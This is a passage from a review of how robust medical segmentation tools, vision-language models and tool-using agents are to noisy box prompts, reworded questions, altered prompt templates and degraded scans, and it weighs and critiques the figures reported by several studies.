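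Traub and Butz (2026), in *Looking Locally*, scaled the error to the size of the box instead. At a noise level of 10%, they moved the centre of the box by 10% of its diagonal and made the sides up to 10% longer or shorter. They used everyday and synthetic images, not medical ones. A shift of ten pixels across and ten down moves a 400-pixel box by 2.5% of its diagonal and a 100-pixel box by 10%, so their results roughly continue the table of IoUs. The seven SAM and SAM2 models lost 0.3 to 0.6 points of IoU (on a scale of 0 to 100) at 2.5% noise, 7 to 11 points at 10%, and 28 to 33 points at 20%. For the 30-pixel nodule, the same ten-pixel shift would be 33%, which is larger than any they tested.

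Traub and Butz's own model, FLIP, was the most accurate with exact boxes but the least robust to errors in them. It samples the image mostly around the prompted object and never marks pixels outside the box. Its largest version scored 79.5 with exact boxes, ahead of every SAM model, but fell to 68.6 at 2.5% noise and 42.0 at 10%. SAM2's largest version fell from 75.8 to 65.8 at 10% noise. SAM processes the whole image before it uses the box, so it still has the information it needs to correct a misplaced box. A medical agent that reasons from a crop has a similar weakness to FLIP, unless it goes back to the original image.

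### How far off are the boxes that people draw?

Random noise is a good test only if it resembles real errors. *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 crowd workers, half on phones and half on desktop computers. Fifty people drew a box for each of 500 images, 150 of which were medical (heart MRI, breast ultrasound and a mixture of other scans). Each worker saw the full image for three seconds, then only the target for three seconds, and then drew a box on the full image from memory.

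The researchers scored each box's error as 1 − IoU plus penalties for a displaced centre and a different shape. The curve they fitted to these scores has a mean of about 0.22, so the average IoU between a person's box and the exact one was at least about 0.78. Shifting a square by about 6% of its side both horizontally and vertically gives roughly that overlap. By this standard, a ten-pixel error is ordinary for a person drawing a box 150 pixels wide, but it is five times the ordinary error for a 30-pixel nodule and less than half the ordinary error for a lung.

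These ordinary errors still affected the masks. On breast ultrasound, the most accurate model, SAM-HQ 2, scored an IoU of 77.9 with exact boxes and averaged 69.3 with boxes drawn by people. Its scores on the same image typically had a spread of about 10 points between people. MedSAM averaged 63.4 with a spread of 7.8, so its medical training made it somewhat steadier but not more accurate.

A better box didn't reliably give a better mask. On most of the datasets, the correlation between box quality and mask quality was 0.4 or less. To find out why, Moskalenko and colleagues took a few images and tried every possible width and height for a box centred on the object, about a million boxes per image. SAM's masks were good over large ranges of box sizes, but their quality dropped sharply at the edges of those ranges and at isolated sizes within them. Two boxes that differed by one pixel could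 produce completely different masks.

This is compatible with the tiny losses at 2.5% noise, which are averages over thousands of objects. Like the accuracy drop, these averages can hide large changes in individual cases. If one object in fifty loses 25 points and the others lose nothing, the average falls by half a point.

Moskalenko and colleagues also searched for the worst box that a person might plausibly draw. They started from the exact box and took 50 steps, each time using the model's gradients to move the edges in a way that would make the mask worse. A penalty kept the box similar to those in the user study. On breast ultrasound, the smallest SAM model's score fell from 77.6 to 55.9, and the largest SAM 2.1 model's fell from 80.2 to 49.0. Of the three models built for medical images, MedSAM's score fell least, from 66.9 to 56.6, and SAM-Med2D's fell most, from 71.9 to 12.5.

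These are worst-case bounds, not expected losses. The search needs the correct mask to find the worst box, and its realism test checks only one summary number. The search's heart MRI results are also hard to use, because the smallest SAM model scores 28.5 with exact boxes there but 89.8 in the user study, even though the user study drew on half of the same images.

Crowd workers are also an imperfect substitute for radiologists. They had just seen the target, so their errors came from misremembering it or drawing imprecisely. A radiologist who draws a box around a hazy patch of pneumonia also has to decide where it ends, and another radiologist may reasonably decide differently. Realistic noise for a medical agent should therefore be based on several radiologists' boxes for the same findings, with separate estimates for sharp-edged nodules and hazy opacities. An agent's own boxes may have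 different errors, since a grounding tool can pick the wrong structure.

### Can training make the tools more tolerant?

The obvious remedy is to train the tool on imprecise boxes. Haralovic and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM on skin lesions using six methods. They tried each method with exact boxes, boxes with a fixed error of 20 pixels, and boxes with a random error of 0 to 100 pixels. On new skin images of the same kind, training with random errors worked best for all six methods. When the boxes were 200 pixels too large, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.84 if trained with random errors but 0.71 if trained on exact boxes, which is worse than MedSAM without fine-tuning (0.77). Training with random errors slightly lowered the score on exact boxes, from 0.96 to 0.94.

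On breast ultrasound and mammograms, which the fine-tuning hadn't included, training with random errors gave the worst results of the three options for all six methods. The most extreme case was LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network. Tested on mammograms with exact boxes, MedSAM scored 0.69 before fine-tuning, 0.51 after LoRA with exact boxes and 0.21 after LoRA with random errors.

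Haralovic and colleagues still conclude that random errors produce the most reliable models, but that conclusion depends on how they average the results. They give equal weight to familiar, similar and unfamiliar images, and the first two groups are both skin lesions. With this weighting, full fine-tuning with random errors beats the original MedSAM by 0.013. If each of the four datasets counts equally, the advantage shrinks to about 0.002. For an agent that sends many kinds of scans to one segmentation tool, the results on unfamiliar images matter most, and the original MedSAM is hard to beat on those.

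Part of the trouble may be that a fixed pixel error in the training boxes suits only one size of target. A model that learns to look for a skin lesion inside a box 100 pixels too wide has learned a poor rule for mammograms. Li, Yuan and Tan (2025), in *Optimization of MedSAM model based on bounding box adaptive perturbation algorithm*, scaled the training errors to the size of the target and included boxes that were too small as well as too large. Scaling alone reduced the error rate on small tissues from 18% to 6%, and both changes together reduced it to 2%. On boxes that were too small, the average Dice score rose from 73.4% to 90.7%, mostly because the model had seen such boxes in training.

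Li and colleagues found that boxes that were too small reduced performance more than boxes that were too large in all three models they compared. The score of LiteMedSAM, a smaller version of MedSAM, dropped from 94.1% to 92.1% with enlarged boxes and to 78.2% with shrunken ones. This is as expected, since a box that is too small excludes part of the target. The evidence is limited because they had only 74 sets of CT images, kept a tenth of those for testing, and don't report how much they shrank or enlarged the boxes.

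Another remedy is to have a small network draw the box. In *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation*, Movahedisefat, Fateh and Mohammadi (2026) trained one that predicts the box's width, height and centre from the image features around a single click. MedSAM almost always failed when given only the click, with Dice scores between 0.02 and 0.11 on four datasets. With the predicted box and no further training, it scored between 0.73 and 0.89.

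Exact boxes gave scores between 0.90 and 0.96, so the predictor recovers most of the loss. The remaining gap is hard to predict from the quality of the boxes. The predicted boxes were best on lung CT, with an average IoU of 0.79, yet lungs had the largest gap (0.73 against 0.96). On abdominal CT, the average IoU was only 0.63 and the gap was 0.05. Fine-tuning part of MedSAM on the predicted boxes nearly closed the gap for lungs, which suggests that MedSAM can adapt to the typical errors of whatever supplies its boxes. The predictor also needs the click to be on the target, so in an agent something else would have to find the target first.

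### When does a worse mask change the answer?

None of these segmentation studies tested clinical questions, and a lower segmentation score doesn't necessarily change a clinical answer. Errors often shrink between the box and the mask. Movahedisefat and colleagues found that 32.7% of the predicted boxes for small targets had more than twice the correct area, but only 6.5% of the resulting masks did.

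The step from mask to answer can reduce the error further. If a mask misses the outer 10% of a round nodule's area, the measured diameter falls by about 5%, so a 10-millimetre nodule measures 9.5 millimetres. That matters if a guideline's cut-off is 10 millimetres, but not if it is 6. A mask with a Dice score of 0.6 may be as good as a perfect one for determining whether there is a nodule or which lung it is in. But a mask with an excellent score can still give the wrong answer about whether a tumour touches a blood vessel, because that depends on a few pixels at the edge.

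This may be one reason Meissa lost only a few points under box noise. But its average could hide larger losses on small findings, and the Meissa paper doesn't break the results down by box size.

### A box around something that isn't there

The errors discussed so far are imprecise boxes for findings that are present, but a grounding tool can also return a box for a finding that is absent. IoU can't measure this error because there is no correct box to compare with, and adding noise to a box's coordinates doesn't test for it.

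Chen and colleagues describe such a case from ChestAgentBench. A 70-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve had a large white mass in the lower left side of her chest. Meissa called four tools. The tool that answers questions about X-rays found no tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. The phrase-grounding tool still returned a location for "tension pneumothorax". The report generator described fluid and collapsed lung tissue, which the classifier scored at 0.60 and 0.53.

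Meissa used the location as confirmation and output a diagnosis of tension pneumothorax. The mass was a teratoma, a tumour that can contain several types of tissue, and the correct answer was to remove it surgically. A tension pneumothorax calls for an urgent procedure to let air out of the chest, so this mistake would have been dangerous in a clinic.

In the developers' own example of the teenager with the normal X-ray, the grounding tool twice returned nothing. Their explanation that grounding tools return coordinates for any phrase, whether or not the finding is present, is therefore too strong. A box from this tool may be some evidence that a finding is present, but perhaps very little. Suppose a tool returns a box in 95% of cases where the finding is present and in 50% of cases where it is absent. If 1% of patients have the finding, a box raises the probability from 1% to only 1.9%.

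An agent can avoid the mistake by confirming that a finding is present before asking where it is. MedRAX did this in the effusion example by calling the classifier before the grounding tool. The instructions Gemini followed when producing Meissa's training data contained a similar rule. For serious conditions, they ranked the report generator and a confident classifier above grounding, and allowed a location to override a clear report only if the classifier score was also high. Meissa's own instructions omitted these rules because its developers expected it to learn them from the examples. In this case, Meissa followed the grounding tool, which the rules ranked lower, even though no other tool supported the result.

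## Do reworded questions and changed prompt formats change the answer?

In this field, "paraphrase" refers to three different changes. A tester can reword the user's question, reword what a tool returns, or keep both and change the template around them, for example by reordering the answer options, changing the worked examples, or giving the model a different role.

Meissa's developers reworded tool outputs and altered the template, and neither change lowered their agent's score by more than four points on any benchmark. The large studies of reworded questions all use models without tools. PSF-Med (Sadanandan and Behzadan) tested chest X-ray models. *Knowing or Guessing?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) used a mixture of radiology and pathology images, and *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used pathology slides. Most studies of templates use medical exam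 questions without images.

These results still matter for agents, partly because an agent chooses the wording when it asks a question-answering tool about an X-ray. If that tool is a VLM, a different wording might have produced a different reply, so wording can affect an intermediate step in a tool chain even when the user's question stays the same.

### 92,856 rewordings of chest X-ray questions

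PSF-Med, which Sadanandan and Behzadan released in February 2026 and revised in April, has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. Four in five ask whether a finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question, and GPT-5-mini removed those it judged not equivalent, leaving 92,856, or about 3.5 per question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs. No panel of clinicians formally reviewed the set, so some changed answers may be correct because the rewording changed the question's meaning.

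The table shows the percentage of single rewordings that flipped each model's answer.

| Model | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned for consistency | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned for consistency | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
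| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |

GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 19.3% of rewordings of the Boston questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 22.8%. These rates can't be ranked with the other models' rates, because these two models answered only the 500 hardest questions. Those questions were chosen because other models often changed their answers when they were reworded.

The kind of rewording matters about as much as the choice of model. Swapping in a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", flipped 6–8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence flipped 10–15%. Changing how the question asks whether a finding is present, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", flipped 25–35%.

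Some of those flips may be reasonable. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow could say no to "Is there an effusion?" and yes to "Is there any sign of an effusion?", because a yes to the second question requires less evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan similarly point out that an ambiguous opacity might get different answers to "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?"

The count of negated rewordings is also inconsistent with their reported rejection rate. The judge reportedly rejected 93.3% of them, yet the final set lists 16,714. At that rate, GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 negated rewordings, more than all the rewordings it produced. If some questions with a reversed meaning stayed in the set, a model was right to change its answer to them.

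Text errors such as typos often seem to do little harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) added typos to health-related texts, replaced words with others that sound alike, and deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and error type. Deleting words did the most damage, probably because it removes information.

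### Two ways of counting flips

PSF-Med's text counts flips by question and its main table by single rewording, which makes a large difference. If each rewording flips the answer independently with probability p, a question with K rewordings flips with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

In one of the paper's analyses, MedGemma-4B flipped on 4.8% of single rewordings. From that rate, the formula predicts flips on 13.7% of questions with three rewordings and 21.8% of questions with five. The measured rates were a little lower, at 12.4% and 18.2%, because flips tend to cluster on the same questions. A tester can therefore raise a model's measured flip rate by about half by writing five rewordings per question instead of three.

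The two definitions don't explain all the differences between the paper's tables. MedGemma-27B flips on 10.6% of rewordings of the Boston questions in the main table but on 8.1% of questions in an appendix. The rate by question should be higher, since one flipped rewording is enough to count a question as flipped. The paper's tests without images also use 2,499 presence questions from Boston, while the filtered benchmark contains 956. Some tables probably use an earlier version of the data. MedGemma-27B flips more than the 4B model across the full set but less on presence questions, and this may be due to different versions of the dataset rather than different kinds of question.

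Measuring accuracy alone would miss much of this instability. Zhang and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions about pathology slides for three VLMs and one text-only model. Accuracy did not detectably change for any of the four, yet 8–23% of the answers changed. New errors and new corrections cancelled out, as in the example of the ten X-rays.

### A steady answer can mean an ignored image

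MedGemma-27B flipped its answers to the presence questions less often than MedGemma-4B, but it also kept 85.0% of its answers without the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model. When Sadanandan and Behzadan swapped in another patient's X-ray, MedGemma-27B changed 19.6% of its answers and MedGemma-4B changed 30.8%. Their main warning is that a model's answers can be stable because it relies on the text of the question.

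A model that reads images correctly can still give the same answer without them. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that reads every X-ray perfectly but says "no" to every blank image would keep half its answers. A rate of 66.4% is therefore closer to what a good model would produce than it looks, though 85.0% is harder to explain this way. MedGemma-27B was also slightly more accurate than the 4B model on the questions with verified labels (74.8% against 71.2%), so its guesses from text may match how common each finding is.

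Unstable answers don't show that a model is using the image either. CheXagent, a third chest X-ray model, flipped its answer on 28.1% of the questions and kept 71.2% of its answers when the image was blank. Both results are worse than MedGemma-4B's.

In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan labelled the answer to a question "dangerous" if it stayed the same under every rewording and also without the image. The table gives results for the Boston X-rays, with flips counted by question.

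| Model | Questions flipped | Same answer without the image | "Dangerous" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 55.1% | 25.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | 20.4% | 65.3% | 58.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 4.1% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 21.8% | 67.9% | 56.4% |

The most extreme result came from the Valencia X-rays, where LLaVA-Rad flipped on only 1.5% of questions but 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous". It got 82.6% of the questions right, while a model that always answered "yes" would have got 81%. A hospital that checked only accuracy and consistency would have judged LLaVA-Rad favorably.

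Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers was −0.89. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because an answer that flips can't count as "dangerous". Replacing the "dangerous" share with the share of all answers that stay the same without the image still gives a correlation of −0.83, but this weakens to about −0.5 without the two most extreme combinations. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since on the Boston X-rays fine-tuning made LLaVA-Rad both steadier and more dependent on the image. The samples are small, with 98 questions for the MedGemma models and 78 for LLaVA-Rad.

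### What changes inside the model

Sadanandan and Behzadan investigated why rewording a question flips a model's answer. They collected 158 cases where this happened with MedGemma-4B and looked for the internal features that differed most between the two wordings. To identify these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

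Feature 3818, in layer 17 of the model's 34, had an activity of 280 or more for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and 50 or less for casual ones such as "Can you see X?" When it was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

They then tested whether the feature caused the flips. For each reworded question, they undid the rewording's effect on this one feature and let the model finish its answer. On average, this restored 44.8% of the lost difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and it reversed 23 of the 158 flips, so the feature is one of several causes.

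Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of questions whose answers flipped from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength had almost no effect. The share of answers that stayed the same when the image was removed also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, so the model didn't become more stable by ignoring the X-ray.

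The feature's meaning is less clear. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan describe it as separating questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. In that paper, the casual question "Does this show pneumothorax?" activated the feature strongly, but PSF-Med lists that phrasing among those that leave it nearly inactive. The paper's main example doesn't fit the new description either. Both of its questions ask about presence, yet the feature was at 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and at 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?"

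### Training models to give the same answer

The same follow-up fine-tuned layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of questions. The training minimised

L = L_consistency + L_accuracy.

The first term measures how far apart the model's yes-or-no probabilities are for the two wordings. The second penalises a low probability for the correct answer to either wording. When the researchers trained on the first term alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, which made its answers perfectly consistent across wordings.

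With both terms, flips on 158 Boston questions fell from 23 to 7 (14.6% to 4.4%). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three questions. On 250 questions from Valencia, which the training hadn't included, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

The researchers chose layers 15 to 19 because feature 3818 is in layer 17, but fine-tuning layers 0 to 10 worked slightly better, reducing the average difference in scores between wordings by 86% rather than 80%. The best place to correct a wording effect is therefore not necessarily where it shows up.

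Jiang and colleagues built RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions based on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, with changes to single words, sentence structure and meaning. One version of LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered 79.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on the original VQA-RAD and 63.9% on the RoMed version. On PathVQA, its accuracy on these questions fell from 90.4% to 64.1%.

These drops are far larger than those in the pathology study or in Meissa's tests, and rewording may not be the only reason. Several AI models wrote the new questions together with new answers, and GPT-4o checked that each question needed the same medical knowledge as the original, which is a weaker requirement than having the same correct answer. Some of RoMed's questions may therefore be new questions about the same topic rather than rewordings. If so, the drop partly measures how well the model generalises.

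Simply training LLaVA-Med on the reworded questions raised its accuracy on the VQA-RAD part of RoMed by about one point, to 65.0%. Jiang and colleagues then added a contrastive term, which makes the model's internal representations of different versions of a question more alike and less like those of unrelated questions. This raised accuracy to 81.4%. They don't report a test without images, so some of the improvement could come from better use of the text.

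### Adding "No consolidation" to the options

The answer options in a multiple-choice question can also cause errors. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which finding was present on a chest X-ray and included a negated version of the correct answer among the options. For an X-ray with consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material), the options might be "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis". The negated option doesn't change the evidence or the correct answer, and it would be a strange reply to a question about which finding is present.

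Some models still chose the negated option most of the time. On 235 questions, MedGemma-4B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL each chose it 153 times, MedGemma-27B 105 times, GPT-4o 25 times and LLaVA-Med never. On a larger set of 135,754 questions, MedGemma-4B chose it 63% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 65%.

Fang and colleagues also tested the models on 210 matched questions with only positively worded options. MedGemma-4B's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7%, which suggests that the negated option caused many of its errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%, so it had more trouble telling the findings apart.

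Asking the models to reason step by step reduced negated choices on these questions, from 153 to 122 for MedGemma-4B and from 153 to 57 for Qwen2.5-VL. On a separate set of 507 questions about which finding was absent, the same prompting increased LLaVA-Med's negated choices from 42 to 446. That increase is less worrying than it sounds because many clinicians would read "Pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax" as the same answer to these questions, but the scoring accepts only the first.

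Fang and colleagues also wrote a rule that corrects the model's output. If a question asks what is present and the model picks "No consolidation", the rule changes the answer to "Consolidation". This raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6%, but the increase is weak evidence of how well the model reads X-rays, because a program that ignored the images and always picked the negated option would score 100% after the same correction.

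The first version of the rule was also sensitive to wording because it relied on a fixed expression in the question. Fang and colleagues tried three rewordings of the questions about absent findings, and the rule missed every error under two of them. They fixed this by adding more expressions to the rule.

### Worked examples, reasoning and option order

The most detailed tests of templates use text-only exam questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. Each question has four options, and "A" is the correct answer to 32.2% of the questions.

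| Prompt | Accuracy | Answered "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Minimal prompt with no instructions | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three worked examples with reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three worked examples | 35.7% | 76.0% |

Worked examples, which developers often add to show a model what they want, lowered accuracy by 11.9 points and led the model to answer "A" three-quarters of the time. Step-by-step reasoning made 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points, a net loss of 238 correct answers, but at least 30% of the answers changed.

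Changing the order of the answer options had even larger effects. MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when the researchers shuffled the options, and to 20.2% when they moved each option along by one place. On average, reordering changed 59.1% of the answers. If these results are right, the model would do no better than chance on any order but the original.

Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. When the model answered 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders, its average accuracy was 45.1%, and on average 70% of the orders agreed with one another. The discrepancy could be a scoring mistake. If the researchers marked the reordered answers against the original answer key, a model that followed the content of the options would score about 17% after a one-place move and 25% after a random shuffle, close to the published figures. When they swapped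 only the wrong options, which leaves the key unchanged, accuracy stayed at exactly 47.6%. The 59.1% figure is therefore doubtful, though the model probably has some preference for certain positions.

Tests on general-purpose models give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and counted a question as flipped if any rotation led the model to choose an option with different content. The flip rate was 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On easier school science questions, it ranged from 6.1% to 30.0%. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU by 7.3 points and lowered its flip rate by 7.2, so step-by-step prompts don't always cause the harm that Sadanandan and Behzadan found.

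### Telling the model that it is a doctor

Developers often start a prompt by assigning a role, such as "You are a senior physician". *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested this practice with five text models that can run on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical datasets in five prompt styles: original, formal, simplified, role-play and direct.

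The biggest effect was on Phi-3 Mini, which scored 48.0% in the direct style and 26.5% in the role-play style on MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions. The results include clear exceptions to Hariprasad's conclusion that role-play prompts consistently lower accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, Llama 3.2 scored 65.0% with a role-play prompt, its best result in any style. On MedQA, the role-play prompt lowered its score by only half a percentage point compared with the original wording.

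Consistency across the five styles did not predict accuracy. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on MedQA but got only 40% of the questions right. On 77 of the 200 questions, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles.

Framing also affects models that read images. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the sentence that introduced the question, SlideChat, a pathology vision-language model, changed about a quarter of its answers. Adding one line describing a persona measurably shifted Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

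### When the format fails but the judgement doesn't

A test program has to extract an answer from a model's reply before marking it. If a new prompt changes the form of the reply, the program may misread it, which looks like a medical error even though the model reached the same conclusion.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and breathlessness, and asked for the diagnosis in JSON, a structured text format, under the label "answer". The model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After a change in vocabulary, it gave the same diagnosis under the label "My answer is". A program that looks up "answer" would find nothing and might mark the case as wrong.

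In an agent, a formatting error can lead to a clinical error as well as a lower score. Agents usually call tools by writing structured text, so a wrong label can stop a call from running. The agent then has to answer with less evidence.

Some extraction errors are harder to spot because the program does find an answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan took the first valid letter in each reply and cut replies off at 256 tokens. Their example of harmful reasoning is a question about a white patch in a baby's mouth, where the correct answer is D, candidiasis. The reply first discusses option A, tuberculosis, and calls it rare in children. It was cut off while discussing the next options, so the program recorded the answer as A.

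That reply contains no final answer, and the "A" may be the label of the first option discussed. The researchers argue that parsing can't explain the loss from step-by-step prompts because only 2.1% of those replies were unreadable. But this count leaves out replies from which the program took the wrong letter. Since most of the failed replies they examined were long, extraction errors could account for much of the 5.7-point drop. Hanna and Feng allowed up to 1,024 tokens, which may be one reason reasoning looked better in their tests.

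Hariprasad's limit of ten tokens per reply may also have exaggerated the harm from role prompts, because a reply that opens with "As a senior physician, I would" uses most of them before reaching the answer. Phi-3 Mini gave no valid answer in 10.5% of its MedQA replies, or about 105 of 1,000 across the five styles. If most of those came from the 200 role-play prompts, they could explain the entire drop. The extreme case was Meditron-7B, a model trained on medical text but not on following instructions. It gave no usable answer in 99% of its PubMedQA replies, so its 2% accuracy there is almost no evidence of how much medicine it knows.

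Better methods of extracting answers from a model's replies can remove much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid extraction rules with a language model that judges whether each reply is correct. On a set of school science questions, one general-purpose model's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts under the rigid rules, a spread of 0.65. With the language model as judge, the spread was 0.17. Well-designed rules gave similarly stable results, so the problem is rigid rules rather than all rules.

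A language model that marks answers can also be sensitive to its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity before they rely on such a model. The same concern applies to PSF-Med, which used a language model to decide which rewordings were equivalent.

Misread replies can't explain all the flips. PSF-Med excluded replies that it couldn't read as yes or no. The follow-up compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" directly, so there was no written reply to misread, and it still found flips on 14.6% of questions.

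### Remedies that don't need retraining

Prompt normalisation rewrites every question into a standard form before it reaches the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan used the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" and a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms, so "Big heart?" became a question about cardiomegaly. Flips on the Boston questions fell from 15.6% to 12.4%, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Normalising prompts and suppressing feature 3818 together reduced flips to 9.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points from the original.

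The improvement is surprisingly small. When two wordings map to the same template, the model receives identical input and, with the settings used here, should give identical answers. The remaining flips must therefore come mostly from wordings that the dictionary mapped to something else or didn't recognise, which was the case for 12% of questions. A more thorough system could remove many more flips, but it would need to keep details that this template leaves out, such as the side of the body or the size of a finding.

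A tester can ask the same multiple-choice question with the options in several orders and take a majority vote. With four orders, Sadanandan and Behzadan got 49.0% accuracy from MedGemma-4B, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. The gain over the original order was about 1.4 points, within the margin of error. In Hanna and Feng's tests, having the model reason first and then voting across rotated orders gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

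Voting takes an agent a lot of computation, because each order can start a new run with its own tool calls. It also can't correct an error that appears in every run, such as a false report from the same classifier. But even if the vote doesn't help, disagreement between runs can identify cases that a clinician should check.

An option that takes less computation is to skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. This raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8% and nearly eliminated its preference for certain answer positions. MedGemma-27B scored 64.5% with this method on 1,000 questions. That score isn't comparable with the one for its written answers, which were to PubMedQA questions, although Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the difference as a gain of 26 points. The method works only when the developer has access to the probabilities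 and the answer is a choice from a fixed list. An agent could use it for its final choice, but would still need to write text to call its tools.

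## What happens when images are degraded, blanked or swapped?

Scans can vary as well as the wording of questions. A patient moves during an MRI, a low-dose CT comes out grainy, or a file fails to load. In an agent, these problems can affect the original image or an image that a tool returns later. Most evidence about original images comes from testing models without tools on medical questions, while most evidence about returned images comes from general-purpose agents, with Meissa as a rare exception.

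### Artefacts in the original scan

An artefact is a distortion caused by the equipment, the patient or the operator. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) asked models whether disease was present in 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 retinal images from optical coherence tomography (OCT), half of them normal. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation to the images. Weak artefacts left the images readable, while strong ones made them impossible to judge.

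Average accuracy on the unaltered images was 64.5% for MRI, 60.2% for OCT and 60.4% for X-rays. Weak artefacts lowered it by 3.34%, 9.06% and 10.46% in relative terms, or roughly 2, 5 and 6 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50%, so on X-rays the models started only about 10 points above chance and lost more than half of that margin.

Individual results varied much more. Weak noise cut the X-ray accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a medical model that outputs probabilities instead of text, from 76.0% to 46.6%. Cropping the MRI images raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.9%, a gain of about 17 correct answers out of 200, perhaps because it removed empty background. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's MRI accuracy by a relative 8.9%, but this may have little to do with vision, because Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as errors and some models refused fewer questions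 when the images had artefacts.

*Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RobustMed-Bench, which adds artefacts specific to each type of scan. Its main version has 1,500 questions from SLAKE. When CT images had stripes caused by taking too few X-ray views, accuracy on closed-ended questions fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5 Mini, 5.0 for GPT-4o mini, 11.4 for InternVL-3-9B and 13.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, also lost only 1.4 points, but it had been trained on SLAKE data. On open-ended questions, Lingshu-7B's score for matching the words of the reference answer fell by 15.3 points, the largest drop of the five models.

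The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on closed-ended questions for all six artefacts, before and after a correction that the researchers propose.

| Scan and artefact | Clean image | With artefact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, patient movement | 77.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| MRI, aliasing (overlapping copies of the anatomy) | 77.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| MRI, banding (regular stripes) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
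| CT, too few views | 73.5 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| CT, low dose | 73.5 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| X-ray, patient movement | 88.9 | 80.6 | 87.5 |

The uncorrected MRI percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 questions. If so, banding reduced the number of correct answers by one and aliasing reduced it by 14. Aliasing lays one part of the anatomy over another, so some of those 14 questions may no longer have been answerable from the image.

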